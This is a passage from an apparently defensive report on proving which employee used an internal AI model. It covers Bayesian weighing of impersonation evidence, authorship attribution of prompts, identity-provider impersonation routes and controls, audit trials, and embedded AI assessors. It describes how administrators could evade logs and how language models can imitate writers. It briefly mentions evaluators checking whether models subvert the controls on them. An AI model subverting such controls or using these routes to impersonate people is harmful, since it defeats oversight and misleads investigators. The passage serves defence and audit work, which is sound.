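At 97%, many companies would suspend Bob that afternoon. But the calculation counts some of the evidence twice. An honest employee who loses her phone needs a reset and then signs in with a new phone, so the same event produces both findings. The figure of 0.03 is for ordinary sessions. Once the investigator knows there was a reset, the probability that an honest user has a new device rises to 0.45, and the device adds only a factor of 2:

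```
Prior odds that someone else acted      1 : 99
Reset             0.5 ÷ 0.005           × 100
New device, given the reset
                  0.9 ÷ 0.45            × 2
Result            200 : 99              67%
```

The same result is easier to see by counting entries. Of 20,000 disputed entries, someone else made 200 and the named person made 19,800. A reset preceded 100 of the entries someone else made and 99 of those the named person made. A new device followed the reset in 90 of those 100 entries and in about 45 of those 99. So someone else made about 90 of the 135 entries that, like Alice's, followed a reset and a new device. The chance that Alice sent the requests is now about one in three, up from about one in thirty.

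The company should next look for evidence that a lost phone wouldn't also explain. Suppose it can find a recording of the help-desk call for 90% of genuine resets but only 5% of hostile ones. If the recording is missing, the probability that someone else acted rises from 67% to about 95%. If it exists, the probability falls to about 10%. Looking for the recording is therefore more useful than spending another week searching for unusual details about the new phone.

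Vink recommends drawing such cases as a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each finding to the events that could have caused it. In Alice's diagram, "lost phone" would have arrows to both the reset and the new device, which would make the double counting hard to miss. Vink also argues that there is no single correct likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on what the examiner includes. The probabilities are often based on an expert's judgment, and writing them down lets other people dispute them.

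According to Vink, setting the prior usually isn't the forensic examiner's job. In this example, the examiner would report that the two findings together are 200 times more likely if someone else acted, and whoever decides the case would supply the starting odds, which greatly affect the result. If someone else acted in only one case in 1,000, the same findings give a probability of about 17% that someone else acted in this one. Even if someone else very probably acted, that person may not have been Bob.

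### "An administrator could have done it"

Now suppose that Alice did send the requests, and that the logs show no reset, new device or other change. She replies that four super-administrators could have acted as her. That is true whether or not she sent the requests, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 99 because the prior already allows for people with such powers.

American courts treat similar arguments much the same way. The Department of Justice manual cites a ruling that the possibility of altering computer data is "plainly insufficient to establish untrustworthiness". Another court noted that if a company had to prove its security was airtight, almost no computer record would be admissible, since someone could always suggest a better system. Without specific evidence of tampering, the possibility affects how much weight a record gets but doesn't make it inadmissible.

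In *People v. Hall* (1986), the Supreme Court of California held that defendants may present evidence that someone else committed the crime if it could raise a reasonable doubt, but that another person's motive or opportunity alone isn't enough. The court repeated in *People v. Panah* (2005) that there must be evidence "linking the third person to the actual perpetration of the crime". These rules govern what a jury may hear and don't bind a company's inquiry, but they are a useful test of Alice's argument. A super-administrator's power to reset her password shows only opportunity, so under this test she would also need evidence linking the administrator to the session, such as a reset forty minutes before it.

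A search that finds no link is also evidence, but its strength depends on how many impersonations the logs would reveal. If the company's logs would reveal 95% of them and show none here, the probability that someone else acted falls from 1% to about 0.05%. If they would reveal only 20%, it falls to about 0.8%. For much of Horizon's history, the Post Office's records were closer to the second case. A company that wants to dismiss Alice's argument must first show that its logs would have revealed an administrator's impersonation.

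Such a defence can succeed even when no trace supports it. CERIAS's *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* describes the British case of Caffrey, an admitted hacker accused of an attack on the Port of Houston. He argued that other hackers had framed him with malware that then wiped the evidence, and he was acquitted. Such a claim is hard to disprove because it accounts for the missing evidence. In Alice's case, the investigator could ask which administrator was able to erase the entries, and whether the vendor's copies have the same gap.

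*R v F (2025)*, by Ali (2025), describes a more thorough way to test the claim. A man accused of possessing illegal images said that someone had hacked his phones, and Ali examined this claim as an expert witness. He first considered whether hacking was possible. The defence cited warnings about leaked passwords, but some of the material was in an app that required control of a phone number. Hacking both of the man's phones, which were up to date, would also have required undisclosed flaws worth millions of dollars.

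Ali then searched copies of the phones. A scan of the iPhone found possible signs of an intrusion, but he concluded that they came from the defendant's own browsing about security tools. Finally, he worked out that the files had arrived through the messaging app Telegram. The defendant had asked to join a group there, and the app automatically downloaded most of what the group's members shared. At trial the defendant accepted that nobody had hacked him and blamed friends who had used his phones. The jury convicted him.

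This is one case, told by one of its experts. Ruling out an intruder did not explain how so many files had appeared, and the explanation involved both a deliberate act and an automatic process. If Alice's inquiry rules out Bob, it should likewise establish whether she typed the requests or an agent generated them from an instruction she had forgotten.

### Who wrote the prompts?

If the company kept the text of the forty requests, their content may help identify the writer more than their style. The Justice Department manual describes a case in which a court accepted that a chat-room user was the defendant, partly because the user had given the defendant's name and home address. Such details are weaker evidence that Alice wrote the requests, since an administrator could look them up.

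Writing style might seem harder to fake, and language models have become good at recognising it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time and asked who had written it, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Their main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorised who wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 possible names raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

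Alice's investigator would have a much shorter list of candidates, but the method depends on the model already being familiar with the writer's work. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the right person for fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing. If Alice has published thirty papers and Bob has published none, a model may name her simply because she is the only one it can recognise. Prompts are also usually much shorter than reviews, and Desai and colleagues found short texts harder to attribute.

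Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, took 20 real prompts from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users and trained programs on most of each user's prompts. The median prompt was 98 characters long. Given a new prompt from one of these users, their best system identified the user 64% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Most of the signal came from word choice. Some of it may reflect topic, which a careful impostor would copy.

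But the investigator's question is whether Alice wrote these particular prompts, and the programs were much worse at rejecting outsiders. When Patel and colleagues set their best program for this task to accept only 1% of outsiders' prompts, it accepted just 16.6% of genuine ones. A match would be about 17 times as likely if Alice wrote the prompt as if an outsider did. A failure to match would be only 1.2 times as likely if someone else wrote it, which would move the earlier 67% to about 71%. The test was harsher than Alice's case in one way, because it compared each outsider with every known user and kept the closest match. However, the users' identities came from internet addresses, which several people may share.

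The 1% figure also depends on outsiders not trying to sound like anyone else. Bob could ask a model to write like Alice, and the evidence on how well that works is mixed. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their writing. Gemini 3 Pro passed as the reviewer 32.5% of the time, and the others 2.5% at most. Gemini did this largely by copying: with a simple prompt, it reused 743 sentences exactly, compared with 58 repeated between the two halves of the reviewers' own samples. An investigator should therefore check whether the disputed prompts repeat whole sentences from Alice's old ones.

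Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, likewise found that simple imitation did not get past established tests. But Gupta and Ishihara cite other work in which more elaborate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time. Newer models may not need samples of the target's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and asked it to write two comments as that user. The model had prior knowledge of 166 users whom it had also identified from real comments. For 74 of them, it then attributed at least one of the imitations to the target.

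Agents weaken the evidence further, because they write many of their own requests. If Alice's agent wrote 39 of the 40 prompts, the style of those 39 comes mostly from the model behind the agent, and Bob's agent might write the same way. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, models named the human author of only 1–4% of public reviews that appeared to be AI-written. The investigator should look for the instruction that started the session, which a person is more likely to have typed. Even without an agent, 40 prompts about one task aren't 40 independent tests.

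Anyone who runs such a test should do it blind, with names and account details removed. In an early trial, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool quote the account holder's email address when identifying a text that person had written. The tester should also mix the disputed prompts with known ones by Alice, Bob and several other colleagues. If the method can't sort the known prompts correctly, its results on the disputed ones are worthless.

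### Who should run the inquiry

If the people who run the identity provider could have acted as Alice, they shouldn't collect the evidence or decide what it means. At Ubiquiti, the team investigating a data theft included Sharp, the employee who had committed it.

Someone with no administrator role, such as the head of internal audit or the general counsel, should lead the inquiry and report to a board member or an executive outside the administrators' chain of command. The lead will probably need an outside forensic examiner. A small company whose four super-administrators are all suspects should ask the identity provider's vendor for the original logs directly, because if one of the four exported them, the company would have to trust that person's honesty.

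The inquiry also needs its own accounts and storage, outside the company's single sign-on. Otherwise a suspect who can reset the lead investigator's password could read the case file or learn which records the examiner plans to request next. If the company suspends the administrators' access, it should copy the logs first and make sure someone trustworthy can still run the system.

If Bob is the only person who understands a particular setting, the examiner can still ask him about it, but he should answer in writing, and someone else should check his answer against the vendor's documentation or a test account. Bob also deserves the same care as Alice. The log lists him as the person who reset her second factor, but someone else may have used his account, so the examiner should check which device it used at 01:34.

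A second examiner can catch errors in the first one's reasoning. In *R v F*, the police sent Ali encrypted copies of the phones' contents and provided the key separately. He reached his own conclusions, and then he and the police detective reviewed each other's work and signed a joint statement. Alice's company could give both examiners the same sealed copies and have each write down their likelihood ratios before they compare notes. If one has multiplied by 30 for the new phone and the other by 2, they can discuss why their estimates differ.

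## Tying a name to a person, and testing the result

Alice's inquiry would be much shorter if fewer people could act as her, or if the model gateway had required something that Bob couldn't supply. Most companies could quickly reduce the number of people who can act as another user by removing permissions and features that nobody needs. A super-administrator can usually restore them, so stopping one takes a check that doesn't depend on the identity provider.

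### Removing and narrowing features

The list of programs with domain-wide delegation is a good place to start, because each can act as any employee. Google advises companies to avoid the setting if a program can work under its own account or ask users for consent. A calendar tool for a small marketing team can ask each member for consent, but companies will probably keep some grants, such as those for company-wide backups.

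For those, Google recommends keeping the service account in its own cloud project, with as few editors as possible. In the earlier example, thirty engineers could act as Alice because they had the Editor role on the service account's project. A separate project with three editors would rule out most of them. Companies can also block people from creating or uploading service-account keys, and stop Google's default service accounts from receiving the Editor role automatically. Blocking new keys doesn't disable old ones, so companies also have to find and delete those.

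A super-administrator can still approve a new grant, but doing so adds an entry to the administrator log, whereas using an old grant does not.

Okta similarly suggests a custom role for adding identity providers, with as few other permissions as possible, so that a company needs fewer super-administrators. It also suggests custom help-desk roles that can't manage the accounts of highly privileged administrators. If those roles also couldn't manage the accounts of anyone who may use an unreleased model, none of the 25 help-desk employees in the earlier example could reset Alice's credentials, but the super-administrators still could.

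Okta can also require administrators to authenticate again before a sensitive change. This stops someone who finds Bob's laptop unlocked or steals his open session, so a change under Bob's name is more likely to be his. It doesn't hinder Bob, who touches his security key again.

Three other controls complement these. Dual approval requires a second administrator to approve a change before it takes effect, so Bob needs an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Temporary elevation gives people administrator powers only for an approved period, so fewer people could have acted at 02:14. Tamper-evident storage exposes later edits to a log, but can't correct a name that was wrong when the gateway wrote it.

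### Putting both names in the record

Support tools should use delegation with a named actor, so that the token contains both "alice" and "bob". If the gateway records the actor, the usage log will also contain both names when honest staff use the "sign in as" button. A super-administrator who wants to hide can still reset Alice's password or add a trust. But once support staff have a tool that records both names, it is much harder to explain a password reset as a way to reproduce a fault.

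The company should also tell Alice when someone acts as her. Okta recommends turning on and testing the emails that warn users about sign-ins from new devices. When a user reports a suspicious sign-in, the report creates an event that the security team can monitor. The emails help with resets, as long as Bob can't read and delete them first.

The gateway could give Alice a more complete notice by showing her its own record whenever she opens a model:

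```
Your last three sessions
Mon 16:20   laptop-0388    chat program    12 requests
Mon 18:05   build-server   coding agent    310 requests
Tue 02:14   laptop-0412    chat program    40 requests
```

Showing Alice every session the gateway has logged under her name would reveal an impersonation through a reset, an added trust, a changed username or a forged token. She may recognise at once that laptop-0412 isn't hers, but if she runs four agents on several servers, she may not recognise all her own sessions. A weekly summary texted to a number that the identity provider's administrators can't change would be harder for Bob to intercept.

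### Keeping the signing key in hardware

A company that runs its own federation server can keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. This prevents anyone from copying the key and using it to forge tokens elsewhere.

The federation volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63C-4, 2025), written for US federal agencies, defines three federation levels. At the middle level, the agencies' identity providers must protect signing keys with mechanisms that meet at least Level 1 of FIPS 140, a government standard for cryptography. Software alone can meet Level 1, so an auditor should ask whether the key is in hardware and whether anyone can export it.

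Someone who controls the federation server can still have the module sign a token for Alice. If the module counts its signatures, the company can check whether it has signed more tokens than appear in the sign-in log. The hardware does not protect against resets, added trusts or changed usernames, because the tokens in those cases come from a provider that the gateway already trusts.

### A check the identity provider can't supply

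Even with all these measures, the gateway accepts anyone who presents a valid token for Alice. It could also require proof from a device-bound key registered to her.

In practice, the gateway sends Alice's security key a random number, the key signs it, and the gateway verifies the signature with the public key it stored when she enrolled. It can then record which key took part:

```
02:14   user=alice   key=K17   internal model   40 requests
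```

If Bob resets Alice's password, he gets a token with her name in it but doesn't have K17. He has the same problem if he adds an identity provider, forges a token or changes his username to hers.

This is the idea behind NIST's highest level, Federation Assurance Level 3. The two lower levels require only a token, but at Level 3 the application must also verify that the user controls an authenticator, such as a security key or smart card. The authenticator must resist phishing, so passwords don't qualify. NIST says this check protects against a compromised identity provider. If it fails, the application must return an error and not start a session.

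A company doesn't need to require this for every request. NIST allows an application to accept a lower level for ordinary work and require Level 3 before more sensitive actions. A gateway could therefore let staff use public models with only a token and require the key for unreleased ones.

#### Who decides which key is Alice's

The two ways to reach Level 3 differ in how well they protect against Bob. A holder-of-key token, issued by the identity provider, identifies the key that the user must prove she has, while an application that uses a bound authenticator keeps its own record of her key.

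A super-administrator may be able to defeat the holder-of-key version by making the identity provider put Bob's key in a token for Alice. NIST says the application should trust the reference to the key as much as the rest of the token. The application must check that a key it hasn't seen before belongs to only one account, but this doesn't establish whose key it is. The method is stronger if a separate authority issues certificates for the keys, as with many government smart cards, and the gateway checks that the certificate belongs to Alice. Bob would then also need a certificate in her name.

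A bound authenticator avoids this because the gateway looks up Alice's key in its own records. The token only has to indicate that the gateway should request a bound authenticator. No two users may share a key, so Bob can't use his own key for Alice's account.

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, looks similar but solves a different problem. It is the subject of the IETF's *RFC 9449*, an internet standard for OAuth. Alice's program creates a pair of keys and proves that it has the private one when it asks for a token. The server that issues the token includes a fingerprint of the public key:

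```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "model-gateway",
  "exp": 1772507400,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the program's public key" }
}
```

The program then signs a short message with each request, and the gateway checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. Unlike a bearer token, this token is useless to someone who copies it but doesn't have the private key.

DPoP doesn't stop Bob from resetting Alice's credentials and signing in as her. When he does, his own program creates a new key pair, and the identity provider correctly ties the token to it. The standard also doesn't require the private key to be stored in hardware, so a DPoP key isn't necessarily bound to a device.

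#### A second party that also vouches for Alice

OpenPubkey, another way to tie a key to a name, works with companies' existing sign-in systems. It uses OpenID Connect, a common protocol for single sign-on. In this protocol, an application can send the identity provider a random value and get it back inside the signed token. Heilman (2023), in *OpenPubkey (Augmenting OpenID Connect with User held Signing Keys)*, explains that the user's program makes this value depend on the user's public key. The provider's signature then covers both the user's name and key, so the user can sign messages that anyone can trace back to that sign-in.

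On its own, OpenPubkey leaves the identity provider as powerful as before. Heilman, who helped design it, notes that someone with the provider's signing key could falsely claim to be Alice and attach their own key to her name. The same is true of OPKSSH, a login tool built on OpenPubkey, which Heilman describes in *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)*. OPKSSH replaces long-lived server login keys with ones that expire after 24 hours by default. Because it adds no trusted party, it is easy to adopt, but the company still has to trust the identity provider.

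The remedy is a cosigner, a separate service that checks the user's second factor itself and signs its own statement of the user's identity. According to Heilman, an application that requires both statements is safe if either the identity provider or the cosigner is compromised, but not if both are. If Bob changes his username to Alice's, the identity provider's statement will name "alice" and the cosigner's will name "bob", so the gateway can refuse the session.

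The cosigner has to be independent of the identity provider, so a different team or an outside company should run it, with its own enrolment records. If it copies its list of users and their phones from the identity provider every night, Bob can change the records in both systems by changing them in the identity provider.

*OIDC²* (2023), a paper on a similar system, identifies another weakness. A malicious application that Alice signs in to could request a token containing its own key and then act as her. OpenPubkey addresses this by accepting tokens only from trusted applications, but *OIDC²* argues that ordinary users can't be expected to judge which applications to trust. This matters less inside a company, where the gateway's operators can keep a list of approved programs, though an auditor should check who can add to it.

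| Method | Who decides which key is Alice's | Does it stop a super-administrator? |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | The server that issues the token | No, but it stops someone who has only stolen a token |
| Holder-of-key token | The identity provider, sometimes with a separate certificate authority | Only if the gateway can check the key against a record that the administrator can't change |
| Bound authenticator | The gateway | Yes, unless the administrator can enrol a key there |
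| OpenPubkey alone | The user's program supplies the key and the identity provider vouches for it | No |
| OpenPubkey with a cosigner | The identity provider and the cosigner together | Yes, unless the administrator also controls the cosigner |

#### What a key at the gateway doesn't cover

If employees reach the model through a chat program, the program may connect to the gateway with its own credentials. Bob can then open Alice's account in the chat program without having to pass the gateway's check. The company would need to require the key in the chat program too, or have the program forward the gateway's signature request to the user's device.

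The gateway's administrators can bypass the check or edit its log, so Bob shouldn't be one of them. He also shouldn't be able to run software on Alice's laptop, which many companies' device-management systems allow. A security key that needs a physical touch is better here than one that signs automatically, because a remote program can't touch it.

Touching a key for every session is impractical with agents, because Alice can't get up at 02:14 to approve what her coding agent is doing. She could instead touch the key at six in the evening to authorise one agent for one task until morning, and the gateway could give that agent its own credential. The log would record both Alice and the agent, with a reference to her approval. Someone who reset her password overnight could not start another agent in her name.

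Even then, Alice may have lent key K17 to a colleague or left it in an unlocked drawer. But a colleague would have to physically take the key, which is much harder to do unnoticed from another building than changing a setting.

### Who enrols a replacement key

Alice will eventually lose her security key, and someone will have to replace it. If Bob can issue the replacement, he can enrol a key of his own in her name, and the gateway's check will then prevent impersonation little better than a password he can reset.

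*Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Web Single Sign-On Systems* (2018) considers a design in which a user's phone holds a separate key for each application. A dishonest identity provider would have to revoke the user's key before impersonating her, and she would notice because she would lose access. The same would happen at the gateway if Bob replaced K17. But if the gateway allows several keys per person, as it should in case one breaks, Bob could add a key without her noticing, because hers would still work.

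To prevent this, NIST requires a user who already has a key to use it before adding another. That stops Bob as long as K17 stays on Alice's account. The rule can't help when Alice has no working key, because she is new or has lost her only one.

NIST lets an application accept a user's own key on first use. The user signs in through the identity provider and presents the new key within five minutes, and the application stores it. The identity provider's token is the only evidence of the user's identity at that point, and Bob can obtain that token. NIST also permits applications to let users remove a key without presenting it, since they may have lost it. It warns that removing the last key creates risks similar to those of account recovery. So Bob could sign in as Alice, report K17 as lost, and enrol a replacement.

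Alternatively, the application's own administrators can issue the key after independently checking the recipient's identity. In NIST's example, the user comes in person, signs in at a workstation that the application's staff control, receives the key and tries it there. NIST also allows administrators to send the key to a verified address, because somebody who intercepts it can't use it without a valid token from the identity provider. That protects against an ordinary thief, but Bob can get the token, so intercepting the key may be all he needs. For access to unreleased models, administrators should hand over the key in person.

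This is affordable if few people need it. Suppose 100 employees may use unreleased models, each has two keys, and there is a 10% chance of losing any given key in a year:

```
100 × 2 × 10%        = 20 lost keys a year
100 × 10% × 10%      = 1 person a year who loses both
```

The other 18 or so people who lose a key can use their spare to enrol its replacement. The estimate assumes that the losses are independent, which won't hold for people who carry both keys in the same bag. Even if ten people a year lost both keys, two employees could meet each person, compare her face with the photograph in her personnel file and ask her manager to confirm her identity.

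Those two employees should have no role in running the identity provider, and they need a way into the gateway's enrolment page that doesn't depend on that provider. If Dana, who enrols keys, opens the page through single sign-on alone, Bob can reset her password, sign in as her and enrol his own key under Alice's name. The administrator log would then show that Dana's password was reset, and the gateway would record Dana as the person who enrolled the key. Dana's account therefore needs a bound key before anyone else's.

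NIST requires the application to notify the user through a separate channel whenever someone adds or removes a key. It gives email as an example, but Bob may control Alice's mailbox. A phone call is better, and a one-day delay before a replacement key works would give Alice time to object. But she would lose a day's access to the model, which matters to a researcher with a deadline. A company that lets managers waive the delay should expect Bob to claim that the case is urgent.

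### Testing with agreed impersonations

A company should have authorised people impersonate test accounts and check whether its logs identify them, because it can't tell from a list of settings whether the logs would reveal Bob.

The auditor begins with an inventory of every account, program and trust that can act as another user. It should cover:

- people who can reset credentials, change usernames or contact details, or add identity providers
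- applications with a "sign in as" button
- programs with domain-wide delegation, and the people who can use their service accounts
- trusted identity providers, their signing keys and the people who can reach those keys
- people who can enrol a key at the gateway or change its settings

According to Google, its Cloud Asset Inventory search tool can show who has access to each service account on its systems, including access inherited from a larger group of projects. The auditor should compile the inventory directly from the systems, because a list from the administrators may omit items they have forgotten or prefer not to disclose.

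Next, the company creates test accounts and gives each one a few weeks of ordinary use to build a history. An employee plays the owner of each account and reports anything odd. Authorised testers then try each route in the inventory. Any new trust should apply only to the test accounts, and the auditor should confirm afterwards that it is gone. Nobody should copy the real signing key for a test. Testers can instead use a separate copy of the gateway, with a test provider and its own key, to check whether the company notices a token that has no issuing event.

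For each trial, the auditor records whose name is in each log and how long it takes before somebody notices. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Route | Name in the usage log | Where the tester's name appears | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | Test user | Administrator log | The test user, after 3 hours |
| "Sign in as" button | Test user and tester | Usage log | Nobody, but the entry is accurate |
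| Delegated program | Test user | Nowhere | Nobody within a week |
| Added trust | Test user | Administrator log | The weekly review of changes, after 4 days |
| Key enrolled by a colleague | None, because the gateway refused the session | Gateway's enrolment log | The enrolment team, at once |

The company should decide before the test what counts as catching an impersonation. A week is a sensible deadline for catching it, since ServiceNow, for example, keeps its detailed impersonation records for only seven days by default. An alert that nobody reads shouldn't count, and neither should an investigation that ends by blaming the test user.

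#### How many trials are enough

Configuration mostly determines whose name appears in a log. If the gateway drops the actor's name in one trial, it will probably do so in the next, so a few trials per route are enough. Testing whether anyone notices takes many more trials, because that depends on people and on chance.

Suppose the company runs 30 trials and catches them all. It can't conclude that it would catch every impersonation. If it actually misses a proportion p of them, the chance of catching 30 in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 30 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

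```
(1 − p)^30 = 0.05       p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30)     = 9.5%
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05      p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300)    = 1.0%
```

If a test produces no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Thirty successes are therefore compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%, and 300 successes with about 1%. A single miss in 30 trials raises the upper bound to about 15%.

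The company could largely dismiss an unsupported claim like Alice's if its logs would reveal at least 95% of impersonations. To show this with 95% confidence, it needs to run 59 test impersonations and detect all of them.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the impersonations the company is worried about. If the 30 trials cover six routes with five trials each, the upper bound for any single route is 45%. An impostor who knows the systems will pick the route the company watches least, so the overall figure could be badly misleading. Getting the bound for every route below 10% would take about 180 trials. A smaller programme could concentrate on the routes the most people can use.

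#### Why announced tests flatter the result

If the security team knows that a test is under way, it will read alerts more carefully and question resets that it would normally ignore. Suppose it catches 98% of impersonations during an announced test and 60% in an ordinary month:

```
chance of catching all 30 in the announced test     0.98^30 = 55%
upper bound the company reports                     9.5%
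actual miss rate in an ordinary month               40%
```

The company has a better than even chance of a perfect score, and would report a miss rate about a quarter of the true one. More trials wouldn't help, because they would measure the team's performance during the test more precisely, but not its performance in an ordinary month.

The trials should therefore be unannounced and spread over several months. At a company whose help desk makes about eight resets every working day, one extra reset won't stand out. Few people need to know about the trials beyond the head of internal audit, a board member and the testers. One tester may have to be a super-administrator, who should then take no part in trying to detect the trials.

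Before the trials start, someone outside the IT department should keep a sealed list of the accounts, routes and dates. Otherwise, if Bob is caught signing in as Alice, he could claim that he was part of the test.

Even unannounced trials may make the company look better than it is, because the testers follow rules, use routes the auditor already knows about, and don't delete evidence. Some features of the test have the opposite effect. For example, an employee playing the owner of an account may be less alert than someone whose own account is at stake. A reasonable board would treat the result as a measure of how the company handles known methods, and would worry more about untested routes.

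### Who could run the test

Internal audit is the obvious candidate, because it reports directly to the board rather than to the people who run the identity provider. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of the models, of the systems around them and of the company's governance. Access controls for unreleased models and the logging of their use fall under systems.

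Gomez and colleagues consider this kind of audit comparatively practical because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills and the controls change more slowly than the models do. Its advantage is that it tests whether controls work in live use. As a contrast, they cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident policies in 2017 but failed to patch known vulnerabilities that intruders then exploited. An auditor who read only a company's policy on administrator access could miss a similar gap between policy and practice.

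Gomez and colleagues compare in-house, outsourced and mixed audit teams. In-house auditors know the systems and can see sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". Outside firms look more independent, and a young company can hire one quickly. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who can call in specialists. For impersonation tests, the specialists should know identity systems, and nobody who recently ran the company's own identity systems should take part.

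High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, which seems often enough for the full set of trials, with a shorter review after any change of identity provider or gateway. Some checks could run automatically every night. For example, a script could use the "sign in as" feature on a test account and confirm that both names reach the usage log, which would reveal within a day if a software update had broken this logging.

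Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who lack enough access to give reasonable assurance should offer only limited assurance and explain why. They put logs in their most sensitive category of information, together with model weights. But an impersonation test doesn't require the weights or anybody's real prompts, because the auditor can work mainly with the test accounts' log entries.

#### Assessors from outside the company

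In autumn 2026, frontier developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing these models and should be independent of the company, for instance by holding no equity in it. People with that expertise may know little about identity providers, so an impersonation test would probably need different staff.

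METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, gives an early indication of how much the public might learn from such a test. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

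Redactions would be easier to justify in an impersonation test, because describing the routes that nobody noticed would help the next impostor. The number of trials, the share that the company caught and whether it had been warned would reveal much less. An assessor should get agreement to publish those three facts before the test starts.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

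All four assignments are about models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and plans to test its monitoring, and that Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. Testing whether one employee can appear in the logs as another would need a new agreement.

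The rules on publication are a reason to run trials. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an OpenAI engineer told an assessor under those rules that the usage log omits the names of support staff, the assessor might be unable to report it. A trial that produced a log entry without the support worker's name would be independent evidence, though OpenAI could still ask for confidential details to be removed.

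The closest published proposal is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It recommends that embedded assessors cover the monitoring, security controls and permissions of internal AI agents, as well as model alignment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An assessor who examines agents' permissions will already need to know which agents can act under an employee's name. Covering administrators who can do the same would add people to the inventory, but the assessor would examine many of the same tokens, service accounts and logs.
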